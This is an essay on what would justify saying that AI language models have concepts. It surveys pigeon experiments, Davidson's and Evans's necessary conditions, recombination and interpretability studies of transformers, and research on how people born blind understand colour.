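# Necessary, sufficient and good-grounds criteria for attributing concepts to AI systems

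## What it means to attribute a concept, and the three kinds of standard

The concept of a tree is, roughly, what someone needs to think about trees in general, rather than to remember or look at a particular one. People routinely attribute concepts to each other, and more hesitantly to animals. In recent years they have disagreed about whether to attribute them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of this disagreement is about how the programs work, but much of it is about what anything would have to do, or be like, to deserve the attribution. Philosophers and psychologists already disagreed about that in earlier research on pigeons.

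### Pigeons that sort trees

In *Natural Concepts in Pigeons* (1976), Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable taught eleven hungry pigeons to sort colour slides. Four learned to identify trees, three water, and four a particular woman, whom a photographer had followed for a year. Half of the 1,840 slides in the tree experiment showed all or part of a tree, near or far, in all four New England seasons. The tree was often off to one side, where a casual viewer would miss it. Each session had 80 slides, shown for about half a minute each. When a slide showed a tree, pecking a lit key brought food every so often. When it didn't, pecking brought no food, and the slide did not change until the bird had gone ten seconds without pecking.

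After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten in which every slide was new to the birds. Each bird's score estimates the probability that the bird pecked faster at a tree slide than at a treeless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the four birds scored around 0.9 and the fourth about 0.75. Scores for water and the woman were a little lower, averaging 0.79 each. The birds did about as well on new slides as on the usual mix of old and new, so they had not simply memorised pictures.

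The experimenters also could not find a simple visual cue that explained the birds' responses. Two treeless slides, one of celery and one of a vine on a cement wall, showed green leaves, yet at least three of the four birds responded correctly to each. The birds also pecked at slides of trees that had no green or no leaves. Herrnstein and colleagues therefore borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, in which the members of a class share overlapping features but no single feature belongs to them all. They argued that the birds' behavior made more sense when described in terms of what the slides depicted than in terms of any pattern of light on the screen. They concluded that all three experiments had "demonstrated a concept involving a class of natural objects".

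Allen and Hauser (1991), in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals*, accept the pigeons' sorting but reject the conclusion that many readers drew from it. Their counterexample is a person who learns to pick distributors out of a heap of engine parts by their general look. A distributor is the part of an older petrol engine that sends current to each spark plug in turn. If the person had no idea what a distributor does, we would hardly say that they had the concept of one. The distributors in the example also share a family resemblance, so the person has learned a loose visual rule, as the pigeons did. The looseness of the rule was the most impressive thing about the pigeons, but the example shows that mastering such a rule isn't enough for having the concept.

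Allen and Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X, which ordinary speech runs together. Recognising an X takes only some way of telling Xs from other things, even one that works only because of local circumstances. Recognising something as an X takes a representation of Xs that is separate from the look, smell or sound by which one spots them. Their clearest illustration is an ant, *Pogonomyrmex barbatus*, whose workers carry dead nestmates out to the refuse pile. The workers go by chemicals that a decaying body gives off, and they will also carry out a scrap of paper or a living nestmate daubed with one of these, oleic acid. In an undisturbed nest, whatever smells of oleic acid is a dead ant, so the ants do recognise dead ants, but they don't recognise them as dead. People also rely on signs of death, but they can come to give a sign less weight. Since the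 arrival of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, they have treated a missing pulse as evidence of death rather than proof.

This proves less about the pigeons than one might expect, and Allen and Hauser add that pigeons may still have concepts. The apparatus gave each bird only one key, so a pigeon that understood trees as places to perch and hide could have pecked in exactly the same way as one that only recognised certain textures. Later work makes the second explanation more likely. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) judge that pigeons probably cope with complicated pictures by reducing them to a few visual features. Allen and Hauser also apply their objection only to concepts that go beyond appearance, which excludes *red* and *square* as closer to perception, but they give little argument for grouping *tree* with *distributor*. A distributor has a function, which the shape-sorter plainly doesn't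 know. It is harder to say what a pigeon would have to know about trees beyond how they look.

### What a concept is

Part of the disagreement is only about the word "concept". Shea (2024) points out in *Concepts* that when researchers on animals ask whether a species has a concept, they are often asking whether its behaviour generalises across a whole category. In that sense the pigeons had one, and the distributor case is irrelevant. The plain term for what the pigeons showed is *discrimination*, which is responding differently to things of a kind than to other things, by whatever means. Psychologists and philosophers who study human thought usually require more than discrimination for a concept. English speakers hear /r/ and /l/ as sharply different sounds, but Shea notes that hearing the difference does not require a speaker to have any representation of /r/ that she could use in deliberate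 thinking. So people, too, discriminate between things for which they may have no concept.

Accounts differ on what a concept is. For Shea, and for most of cognitive science, it is a mental representation. The concept of a tree, for example, is a physical item in the thinker that refers to trees, recurs each time she thinks about them, and combines with other such items to make whole thoughts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on concepts contrasts this with the view, which it credits to Michael Dummett among others, that concepts are abilities peculiar to cognitive agents, not items in the mind. A third view, rooted in Gottlob Frege's theory of meaning, holds that a concept is an abstract object, as a number is. It exists in nobody's head, and different thinkers can grasp the same one.

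Our view of what concepts are determines what would count as finding out whether a system has one. If concepts are representations, behaviour is only indirect evidence of them. Two systems might sort, talk and infer alike while only one has the right kind of representation, and the way to be sure is to examine their internals. If concepts are abilities, having a concept consists in being able to do certain things, and examining the internals tells us at most how the system does them. The question is then which abilities matter. Sorting trees may not be enough, but sorting them and also inferring that a felled tree will yield wood may be. The view that concepts are abstract objects settles less than either, because its defenders must still explain what it is to grasp a concept, and that explanation will normally mention representations or abilities.

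Shea also distinguishes a concept from a *conception*. The concept is the representation, and the conception is the information a thinker has stored with it. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles has a faulty conception, but her concept is still of arthritis. A defender of the shape-sorter could similarly say that she has the concept of a distributor but knows very little about distributors. Allen and Hauser would have to reply that she has no representation of distributors apart from their shape, so learning what they are for would give her the concept rather than add a fact to one she already had. This reply seems right for someone who has only ever handled parts in a heap. It is much less clearly right for someone who has also picked up the word from mechanics and can ask them what a distributor does.

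Whether a system has concepts is a separate question from whether it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Even Shea, who introduces concepts as elements of conscious thought, leaves open the possibility that they also occur in unconscious processing.

### Three kinds of standard

*Concept possession* is the fact that a system has a given concept, whatever that fact consists in. *Concept attribution* is the judgement that the system has the concept. An attribution can be reasonable even though the system lacks the concept, and it can be correct only by luck. Allen compared the difference to a murder inquiry, in which what makes somebody a murderer is a separate question from when it is reasonable to believe that somebody is one. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, quotes the comparison but doubts that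 Allen keeps to the distinction.

Philosophers have proposed three kinds of standard. A *necessary condition* is one that a system must meet to have the concept. Gareth Evans's generality constraint, which requires that a thinker be able to recombine its concepts freely into new thoughts, is meant as a necessary condition. A *sufficient condition*, or a sufficient set of conditions, guarantees that the system has the concept. *Good grounds* are evidence that makes it reasonable to attribute the concept but is neither necessary nor sufficient for having it. Allen offers his three conditions, which concern whether an animal detects and learns from its sorting errors, only as good grounds.

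A domestic example keeps them apart. Suppose the question is whether a neighbour, Ruth, is a grandmother.

| Standard | In Ruth's case | If it is met | If it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary condition | She has had a child | The question stays open | She is not a grandmother |
| Sufficient condition | She has a daughter who has a child | She is a grandmother | The question stays open, since a son may have a child |
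| Good grounds | She owns a mug that reads "World's Best Granny" | It is reasonable to think that she is one | One reason to think so is missing |

In the last column, it is easy to mistake failing a sufficient condition for failing a necessary one. A system that fails a necessary condition does not have the concept, but one that fails a sufficient condition may still have it. A critic who makes this mistake shows that a machine lacks something that would have *proved* it had the concept, and then writes as though this showed that the machine lacks the concept.

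Good-grounds criteria need a little more explanation, because evidence comes in degrees. Suppose that one in ten grandmothers owns such a mug, that one in a hundred other women does, and that Ruth is initially as likely as not to be a grandmother. Finding the mug raises the probability that she is a grandmother from 50 to about 91 per cent, while finding no mug lowers it only to about 48. The missing mug therefore withholds support but is very weak evidence against her being a grandmother. This depends on most grandmothers not having the mug. If nine in ten had one, not finding it would be strong evidence that Ruth is not a grandmother, and owning the mug would be closer to a necessary condition. Similarly, for any test of a concept, how strongly a failure counts against a system's having the concept depends on how often systems that do have it would pass.

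A *defeater* is further information that removes or weakens the support that evidence gave. For example, learning that Ruth bought the mug for fifty pence at a jumble sale shows that the mug is little reason to think she has grandchildren, but it doesn't show that she has none.

The distributor example is a counterexample to the claim that sorting Xs is sufficient for having the concept of an X, because the distributor sorts Xs and lacks the concept. One such case is enough to refute the claim, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* entry reports that many now reject sorting as sufficient. Sorting could still be necessary. It could also still be good grounds for attributing the concept, at least for creatures in which sorting and concepts usually go together. They usually do in people, but nobody knows how often they do in pigeons, and this weakens the case for attributing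 concepts to pigeons more than the distributor example does.

Parellada doubts that good grounds are really a separate kind of standard. In the abstract of *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), the paper that sets out the three conditions, Allen argues that the capacity to detect one's own errors "can only be explained" by an internal representation reasonably identified as a concept. If nothing else could explain the capacity, then any animal with the capacity has the concept, which makes the capacity a sufficient condition. That reading of Allen's sentence is hard to reject, but good grounds still differ from sufficient conditions in how they are affected by counterexamples. A single system that passes the test but lacks the concept would refute the claim that passing is sufficient, while only making passing a somewhat less reliable sign of the concept, just as a few childless owners of granny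 mugs would make owning one a somewhat less reliable sign of being a grandmother.

Nothing so far fixes how demanding a standard should be, and a researcher could always get a positive result by lowering it. In *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, which discusses early work with chimpanzees and bees, Jonathan Bennett (1978) asks for explicit criteria for mental terms. He warns against generous ones because the laxer the criteria for being X, the less anyone learns from hearing that an animal is X. In 1976, Herrnstein and colleagues doubted that anyone could yet instruct a machine to identify acorns or cats, but phone software now does this. If sorting is enough for having a concept, then the phone has the concept of a cat, but saying so adds nothing to the fact that it sorts cats.

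### Language models, and how researchers look inside them

Language models raise the question more sharply, since they do far more with the word "tree" than sort pictures. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains the basics. A language model is an artificial neural network made of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes a result to the next layer. Text goes in as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones before it, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. Given "To be or not to", a trained model should put a high probability on "be". After this *pretraining*, often on trillions of words, developers continue with *post-training* on sample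 conversations and on answers that people have ranked, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so has no concepts. The inference ignores post-training, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. Similarly, knowing that food for pecking at trees shaped the pigeons' behaviour doesn't tell us whether they learned an idea of trees or a knack for textures. Inferring a concept from a good test score is also unsafe, because a model may have met the test questions in its training text or may exploit some superficial regularity in their phrasing. Psychologists separate *performance*, what a system does on a task, from *competence*, the underlying capacity. Millière and Buckner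 treat performance as defeasible evidence of competence, so it can be good grounds for attributing a concept, and contaminated training data would be a defeater.

Researchers can inspect the inside of a language model more fully than the inside of a pigeon, because they can read every number in the model. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, and revises that list at every layer using information from the other tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the vector for "it" takes in information from "class". These changing numbers are the model's *internal activity*. One can picture a vector as a point in a space with many dimensions. A *feature* is a pattern in this activity, or a direction in this space, that responds to some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural.

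Researchers have two main tools for finding features and testing what they do. The first, a *probe*, is a simple classifier that they train to detect a property from the network's internal activity. For example, the opening "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", because the subject is plural even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers record the activity that many such openings produce, label each by whether its subject is singular or plural, and train the probe on some of them. If the probe then labels the rest correctly, the activity carries information about grammatical number. This doesn't show that the network uses that information.

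To test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds, researchers have to change the network's internal activity. One method, *steering*, changes the activity along a chosen direction. If *h* is the vector at some layer and *v* is the direction that a probe has linked to plural subjects, the researcher replaces *h* with *h* + *av*, where the number *a* sets the size of the change and a negative *a* moves the vector towards the singular. If a negative *a* changes the model's verb from "are" to "is" and little else changes, that is evidence that the network relies on this direction when it picks the verb. A related method is to erase the information. Millière and Buckner cite work in which researchers removed the information about number from a model's activity, and the model's verbs then agreed with their subjects less reliably.

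## Necessary conditions: language, the idea of error, and free recombination

Only failing a necessary condition can prove that a system lacks a concept. The most ambitious such condition philosophers have defended is language. Donald Davidson argued that a creature without language has no beliefs, and that without beliefs it has no concepts. He was thinking mainly of dogs and other speechless animals. He also asked what a computer would need in order to think, and his answer was not the ability to produce good English.

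### Davidson's argument

Davidson spread the argument over several essays. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Having a belief requires having the concepts that make it up.
2. Having a concept requires having many beliefs about related things.
3. Having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and with it the idea of an objective truth that one's beliefs may miss.
4. Having the concept of belief requires having a language.

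According to the last three steps, a concept requires beliefs, beliefs require the concept of belief, and that concept requires language. The first step explains why Davidson thinks an animal can't have just one or two simple beliefs. Even one belief requires concepts, and those concepts require many more beliefs.

Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, reserves the word "concept" for creatures that can make mistakes from their own point of view, not only from ours. If discrimination were enough, he points out, an earthworm would have the concept of the edible, and a sunflower would have the concepts of day and night. When an earthworm swallows poison, on his account, the poison has triggered eating, but the earthworm has not mistaken it for food. To have the concept of food, a creature must be able to judge, rightly or wrongly, that something is food.

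Some philosophers reject step 1. Kristin Andrews's entry on animal cognition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hans-Johann Glock and José Bermúdez, who accept that animals can have beliefs that do not depend on concepts. Jacob Beck compares the content of some animal thought to that of the *Mona Lisa*, which shows a great deal that no sentence captures. One of his examples is the rough sense of number that lets people and animals tell which of two groups is larger, if the ratio between them is big enough. Beck argues that no sentence states exactly what they represent when they do this.

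Davidson replies that a creature might build a sort of map of its surroundings, but if it has no idea that the map represents anything, only an onlooker could call the map wrong. This shows only that the creature has no beliefs in Davidson's sense. In any case, Glock attributes beliefs to animals without attributing concepts to them, so his objection does little to support the claim that a dog has the concept of a cat.

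For step 2, Davidson's example is someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake. She must already believe that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, that it is smaller than a mountain, and that a black thing is not green. No particular belief is compulsory, but someone who had none of this sort could not be wondering about a snake. Stephen Stich makes a similar point about the claim that a dog believes there is a bone buried in the backyard. The dog, he says, knows nothing of houses, fences or property lines, so it can't have the concept of a backyard. (By that standard, plenty of four-year-olds can't either.)

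The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* credits Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore with the objection that no two people have quite the same beliefs about snakes, which would mean that no two people could think the same thing about them. Davidson answers that two people can think alike without having matching beliefs, as long as their states of mind are similar enough for each to interpret the other. Some beliefs also contribute much more to a concept than others. Believing that rain comes from condensed water vapour adds a lot to one's concept of rain, while believing that it is raining today adds almost nothing.

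This reply saves step 2 but makes it less useful for arguing that animals lack concepts. If sharing a concept depends on similarity, then a dog that expects cats to run, climb and scratch may have a thin version of the concept of a cat. Davidson accepts a "continuum of cases" and sees little point in deciding where thought begins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his answer was that without speech there could never be adequate grounds for crediting the dog with the *general* beliefs it would need. That may be true, but it is a claim about attributing concepts rather than having them, since the dog could have general beliefs that nobody can confirm.

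### Being wrong, and knowing that one can be

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Davidson describes someone who believes that there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door, and is surprised to find none. He argues that being surprised means recognising a difference between what one thought and what is the case, which requires the idea that a belief can be false. A creature that could never recognise this difference has no beliefs.

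Peter Carruthers, Michael Tye and John Searle deny this. They agree that beliefs are open to revision, but think a creature can revise its beliefs without any idea that it is doing so. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carruthers explains surprise. A mechanism in the head receives two conflicting contents, in this case that there is a dragon in the closet and that there isn't. It reacts to the conflict by raising alertness, widening the eyes and directing attention to the empty closet. On his account, being surprised is being aware of these changes, so the creature doesn't have to think about its own belief.

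Davidson could object that the mechanism compares contents without explaining what gives an inner state content in the first place, rather than making it just another trigger like the worm's poison. But some other theories explain content without requiring the creature to have any idea of truth. They hold that a state is about flies because flies cause it, or because its function is to respond to flies. Step 3 also needs more support than Davidson gives it. Beliefs can be false, but it doesn't follow that every believer must know that they can.

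Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, raises a different objection. "The concept of belief" can mean several things, and she argues that the argument is unsound on each of them. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning between them, and then the conclusion doesn't follow. Three-year-olds illustrate the problem. In a standard test, a child watches somebody put a toy away and leave the room, and then sees someone else move it. Asked where the first person will look, most three-year-olds point to where the toy now is. If this shows that they lack the concept of belief, then step 3 implies that they have no beliefs, even though they can talk. If having the concept requires much less than passing this test, perhaps only looking startled and searching again, then step 3 is more plausible but step 4 is less so, because a dog can do that much without a language.

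Davidson's argument for step 4 is what he calls triangulation. A person can't step outside her own mind to compare her beliefs with the world, but she can compare them with another person's beliefs about the same thing. If one of them thinks it is a snake and the other thinks it is a stick, both have a use for the idea that there is a fact about what it is and that at least one of them is wrong. Comparing beliefs involves ascribing them to others, which Davidson thinks requires language.

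Robert Lurz objects that Davidson's reasons show at most that ascribing beliefs to speechless creatures is *unjustified*. It is plainly possible, since dog owners regularly ascribe beliefs to their dogs. If people can do this by watching a dog's behavior, then in principle another speechless animal could too. Triangulation requires creatures to ascribe beliefs, but the ascriptions need not be justified. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some researchers think chimpanzees ascribe beliefs to each other, though this is highly controversial.

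Davidson's best reply is that a chimpanzee could not get the contrast between true and false from ascribing beliefs if nothing ever corrected its ascriptions. But a chimpanzee would be corrected if it expected a rival to reach for the wrong box and then saw the rival reach for the right one. Talking to others is probably the best way to learn that one's beliefs can be false, but Davidson hasn't shown that it is the only way.

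### What Davidson needed language for

Speech matters in this argument for two reasons. First, it provides evidence of what someone believes. Someone may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although they were the same man, and we can find this out by asking. A dog barking up a tree can't show us whether it believes that a cat is up there or only that a small furry thing is. Second, speech gives the speaker the idea of truth, through disagreement with others about a shared world. A dog doesn't speak, so both the evidence and the idea of truth are missing in its case, and we don't need to ask which matters more.

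A chatbot will distinguish Franklin the inventor from Franklin the postmaster however long it is questioned. If the obstacle to attributing concepts to animals was a lack of evidence, that obstacle is largely gone for language models, provided that the model means by its sentences what we would mean by them. Davidson took up this proviso in "Turing's Test" (1990). Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether one could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Davidson dropped the requirement that the machine pass for a person and asked whether an interrogator could tell, from typed answers alone, that it was thinking.

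Davidson's answer was no. He says that fluent English and sensible replies could not be an accident, so thought must be responsible for them, but the thought may be the programmer's. A programmer could have known what the words stand for and given the machine only rules for connecting words with other words. To find out, the interrogator would have to watch the machine respond to things they can both observe and know something about how it acquired its words. Davidson did not doubt that a machine could think in principle, and he writes that if his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about silicon and not about his friend.

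Davidson's argument requires language in the sense of communication between creatures that respond to the same things and can correct each other about them, so grammatical text is not enough. This makes his condition much harder to apply to machines than to animals. We can tell that a dog has no language by observing it. With a chatbot, we have to find out whether it means anything by its words, and Davidson holds that any system that does is already thinking. Applying the test is then no easier than answering the original question. The fact that chatbots talk doesn't show that they meet the condition. But anyone who uses Davidson to dismiss them can't point to a lack of speech, and has to argue from the chatbots' history and contact with the world instead.

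The effect of step 2 has also changed. In a companion essay, Davidson describes a computer that can report that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays. He says the computer doesn't know this because it has no idea what a flight is, where Turin is, or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He adds that one could supply all of this, and that a machine would need much of the basic information that people have before anyone could sensibly interpret it as believing anything. Current language models can readily answer questions about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, so the condition that easily excluded the computers of 1990 no longer obviously excludes anything. A sceptic can still say that the information is only stored in the model, as in an encyclopedia, and Davidson does distinguish information represented in a system from information the system has. But the sceptic then needs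 a reason other than a lack of related beliefs for denying that the model has the information.

Step 3 is harder to judge. Language models can write fluently about mistakes, including their own, which dogs cannot do. But if a model apologised as readily after right answers as after wrong ones, its apologies would not show that it had the idea of error. How models learn doesn't settle the matter either. Pretraining corrects wrong predictions, which is a little like the mechanism in Carruthers's account of surprise. However, the training program detects the error, and the error is about which word comes next, not about whether there is a dragon in the closet.

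### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans, a British philosopher, proposed a necessary condition that doesn't mention language. Under the simplest form of his *generality constraint* (1982), a thinker who can think that *a* is *F* and that *b* is *G* can also think that *a* is *G* and that *b* is *F*. Someone who can think that Paris is crowded and that Oslo is cold can also think that Paris is cold and that Oslo is crowded. She needn't believe either, or ever have a reason to consider it. Shea gives a version for relations, in which anyone with the concepts of Anji, Bryce and loving can think both that Anji loves Bryce and that Bryce loves Anji. She can also put any other individual she has a concept of in either place. A thinker with concepts of twenty individuals and thirty properties can therefore think 20 × 30 = 600 simple thoughts, and learning one more property adds another twenty.

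A tourist who has learned to say "Where is the station?" as a single string of sounds shows why someone might require this. If he can't ask where the hotel is, or say that the station is shut, he hasn't learned the word "station". Similarly, a creature that could represent Anji loving Bryce but not Bryce loving Anji would seem to have one undivided response to a familiar situation, and no concept of either person or of love. Davidson likewise wants evidence that a creature understands *sun*, *now* and *shining* separately, and can put them together, before we say it believes that the sun is now shining.

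Philosophers disagree about how strictly to take the constraint. If a single missing combination is enough to disqualify a thinker, then people might be disqualified too. Most people have the concepts of the number seven and of baldness, but it isn't clear what they would be thinking if they tried to think that seven is bald. Millière and Buckner note that people also recombine imperfectly in experiments. The alternative is to treat free recombination as an ideal that real thinkers approach more or less closely.

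Research on animals makes the second reading attractive. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp uses the constraint to argue that few animals have thoughts with the structure that we ascribe to them. A dog that can think that it is chasing a cat should also be able to think that a cat is chasing it, and perhaps it can't. Carruthers, among others, disputes the argument. Some animals do recombine a little. Experimenters trained honeybees to fly down whichever corridor matched the colour of the room they had come from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when smells replaced the colours, the bees picked the corridor with the matching smell without further training. Wild baboons keep track of which baboon outranks which, and adjust quickly when two change places. They therefore seem to represent both *a* outranking *b* and *b* outranking *a*, though there is no sign that they can apply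 *outranks* to anything except baboons.

Camp suggests that baboons may manage this with something more like a map or a diagram than a sentence. The parts of a map also recombine, since a mapmaker can put any town beside any river. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Camp admits that maps have trouble expressing thoughts such as "there is a lake *somewhere*", because a map can show a lake only by putting it in a particular place. So a creature could recombine freely within the limits of its format and still be unable to think many things that we can.

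If the constraint is only an ideal, nothing fails it outright, so we can no longer use it to prove that a system lacks a concept. A reasonable compromise is to require *some* recombination and treat anything beyond that minimum as a matter of degree. A representation that occurs only as part of one fixed response, as the tourist's "station" does, would still not count as a concept. The tree-sorting pigeons may have had only representations of this kind.

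### Thinking of what isn't there

Camp also requires that a thinker be able to use a concept when the thing it represents is absent. The pigeons showed what they had learned only when a slide was in front of them. To meet Camp's condition, a pigeon would have to be able to think of a tree while looking at a blank wall, perhaps because it wanted somewhere to perch. This condition fits well with the generality constraint, because a creature that could represent only the scene before it would have little use for combinations that the scene did not contain.

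Language models seem to meet this condition far too easily. A model that takes in only text never has a tree in front of it, so it always uses the word "tree" in the absence of trees. But the condition is supposed to separate creatures that can call up a concept for themselves from those that merely react to what is present, and what is present to a language model is its prompt. A fairer test is whether the model brings in trees when the prompt doesn't mention them. A chatbot asked why a hillside has begun to slide into a village may well suggest that somebody has felled the trees. If it has the concept, it is using it in the absence of the object. But it may instead be continuing a familiar pattern of words, a possibility that experiments on recombination are designed to rule out.

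### Recombination in language models

Any chatbot can write both "Anji loves Bryce" and "Bryce loves Anji", but this proves little, because its training text contains sentences of almost every form, including many about who loves whom. Millière and Buckner describe how researchers avoid this problem by training a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, from scratch on artificial sentences that leave out certain combinations, then testing it on those combinations. A word might appear only as a subject in training and only as an object in the test. Or the training sentences might contain phrases nested one or two deep ("the cup on the table in the hall"), while the test sentences go deeper.

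Standard transformers were almost perfectly accurate at putting known words into familiar structures. But in 2022, when Yao and Koller tested structures that were missing from the training data, the networks failed almost completely. In 2024, Wu, Qiu and colleagues argued that this failure was partly caused by the test. The notation required for the answers contained accidental regularities, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sentence, and the networks had learned these instead of the rule. After the researchers rewrote the training data to remove the regularities without changing what the sentences meant, standard transformers did significantly better.

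Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni changed the training instead. In 2023 they trained a transformer on a long series of small, randomly generated tasks, each with its own rules, so that the network had to learn how to work out a new miniature language from a few examples. On new instructions it was as accurate as people and made some of the same kinds of mistake. Goodale and Mascarenhas in 2023, and Woydt and colleagues in 2025, reported that the network failed on trivial variations of structures it had learned, that its success depended on which label went with which meaning, and that it could not handle more repetitions than appeared in training. Millière and Buckner observe that the verdict depends on what one compares the network with, since people also fall short of perfect rule-following.

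The missing repetitions alone would disqualify the network on the strict reading of the generality constraint, while on the graded reading they show how far its ability extends. Both conclusions apply only to small networks trained on artificial languages. The largest commercial models are harder to test this way because their training text is so broad that it is hard to find a combination they have certainly never seen.

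Other results from 2025 are more favourable. Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject, yet the models made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two. So the models had learned something more general than "match the neighbouring noun". But agreement is a matter of grammar, and mastering it requires no concept of anything outside language.

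Researchers have also looked for the mechanisms that recombination would need. To distinguish "Anji loves Bryce" from "Bryce loves Anji", a system must track which individual fills which role. Computer scientists call this *variable binding*, and critics long doubted that neural networks could do it. In 2025 Wu and colleagues found that transformers trained on an artificial dataset developed specialised circuits for it and used their internal activity as a kind of addressable memory. The same year, Tang and colleagues worked out the procedure a transformer had learned for a recombination task. Some of its components passed on information about position, and others used this to fetch the right item.

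Both of those networks were built for the laboratory, but Feng and Steinhardt had already found a binding mechanism in actual language models in 2023. When a model reads that Anji lives in Paris and Bryce lives in Oslo, it adds one vector, *t*₁, to its representations of both Anji and Paris, and a different vector, *t*₂, to its representations of both Bryce and Oslo. These vectors work as tags, so when a question about Anji comes up, the model can look for the city with the same tag. Millière and Buckner take such findings to suggest that transformers can compute systematically over representations with parts. This bears on the generality constraint because a tag that is separate from what it labels could, in principle, tie any person to any city. The binding mechanism is the best evidence so far that models do more than reproduce familiar strings. It doesn't show that the tagged items are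 concepts, because the model could match tags in the same way whatever they were attached to.

### How to refute a necessary condition

One clear case of a system that has a concept without meeting a proposed necessary condition is enough to refute that condition, but it is hard to get people to agree on the case. A black swan refuted the claim that all swans are white because everyone accepted that it was a swan. Andrews thinks that research on animals has refuted Davidson in the same way. But Davidson had already granted that animals make fine discriminations and learn complicated routines, and he would accept most of the new findings while denying that they concern beliefs. One side can validly argue that language isn't necessary because chimpanzees have concepts, and the other can validly argue that chimpanzees don't have concepts because language is necessary.

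A good counterexample is therefore a case that both sides accepted before the argument began. Three-year-olds are the best available counterexample to step 3, because hardly anyone would deny that a child who asks for a biscuit has the concept of a biscuit. They aren't a counterexample to step 4, because they can talk. Infants and chimpanzees can't talk, but whether they have concepts is much more controversial.

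Language models can't yet serve as counterexamples to any of these conditions. Suppose a model talks sensibly about trees but fails a fair test of recombination. Someone already convinced that it has the concept of a tree will conclude that free recombination isn't necessary for concepts, while someone who already accepts the generality constraint will conclude that the model lacks the concept. The test result can't decide between them, because they disagree about whether the model has the concept at all.

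## Necessary conditions: connection to the senses and the world

Probably the most common reason for denying that a language model has concepts is that nothing connects its words to things in the world. For example, the model has been trained on a great deal of text about lavender but has never smelled any. Cognitive scientists call the missing connection *grounding*. People who object that models lack grounding may have any of three necessary conditions in mind.

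The *experience condition* requires a thinker to have perceived something in order to have the concept of it. The *interface condition* requires a concept to be linked to systems for perceiving, moving and feeling, so that thinking of lavender can call up its colour and scent. The *function condition* requires the system to have the function of responding to the thing itself, and not only to the word for it. A system that handles only text seems to fail all three, so discussions of language models often treat them as one condition. But they are distinct. A smoke alarm has the function of responding to smoke though it has never experienced anything, and a person born blind can talk about red without having seen it.

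### Colour without sight

John Locke thought that people born blind could have no real knowledge of colour. In a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes the intuition behind this view: a blind person could learn that marigolds are "yellow" and tomatoes "red" as arbitrary facts, but would miss any deeper understanding. Many people suspect the same of language models.

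*Congenitally Blind Individuals Theories and Inferences About Object Color* (Kim, Yazzolino and colleagues, 2019) reports how Bedny's group tested the idea on twenty blind and twenty sighted adults. The researchers asked each person for the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and manufactured things, such as cars, and how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. The blind participants were less likely to know that bananas are yellow. But like the sighted participants, they inferred that two bananas are more likely to match than two cars, and they made similar inferences about objects that were new to them. They could also explain in detail why things have the colours they do. If Locke were right, we would expect blind people to know the arbitrary facts about colour but lack this understanding.

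*Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) presents this as evidence against the empiricist view. Blind and sighted participants also both made an exception for manufactured things whose colour matters to their use, so they expected two stop signs to match. For familiar objects, though, the blind participants drew the contrast between natural and manufactured things a little less sharply than the sighted participants did.

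*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on how blind people work such things out. The researchers asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The sixty objects came in pairs of similar shape. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job but didn't help the other, or hindered it. One pair was a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and another was fruit sweets and mild painkillers. Both groups estimated more colours for the objects that benefited from them, by about the same margin. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 with the average of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for individual sighted participants (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). When asked about the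 fairy tale book, one sighted participant said that the ones at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours catch a child's attention.

Blind people's knowledge of appearances has gaps, and *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes two earlier studies that found some. In one, only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. In the other, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. In Shea's terms, these are differences in conception, the information stored with a concept, and they don't show that blind people lack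 the concept of red.

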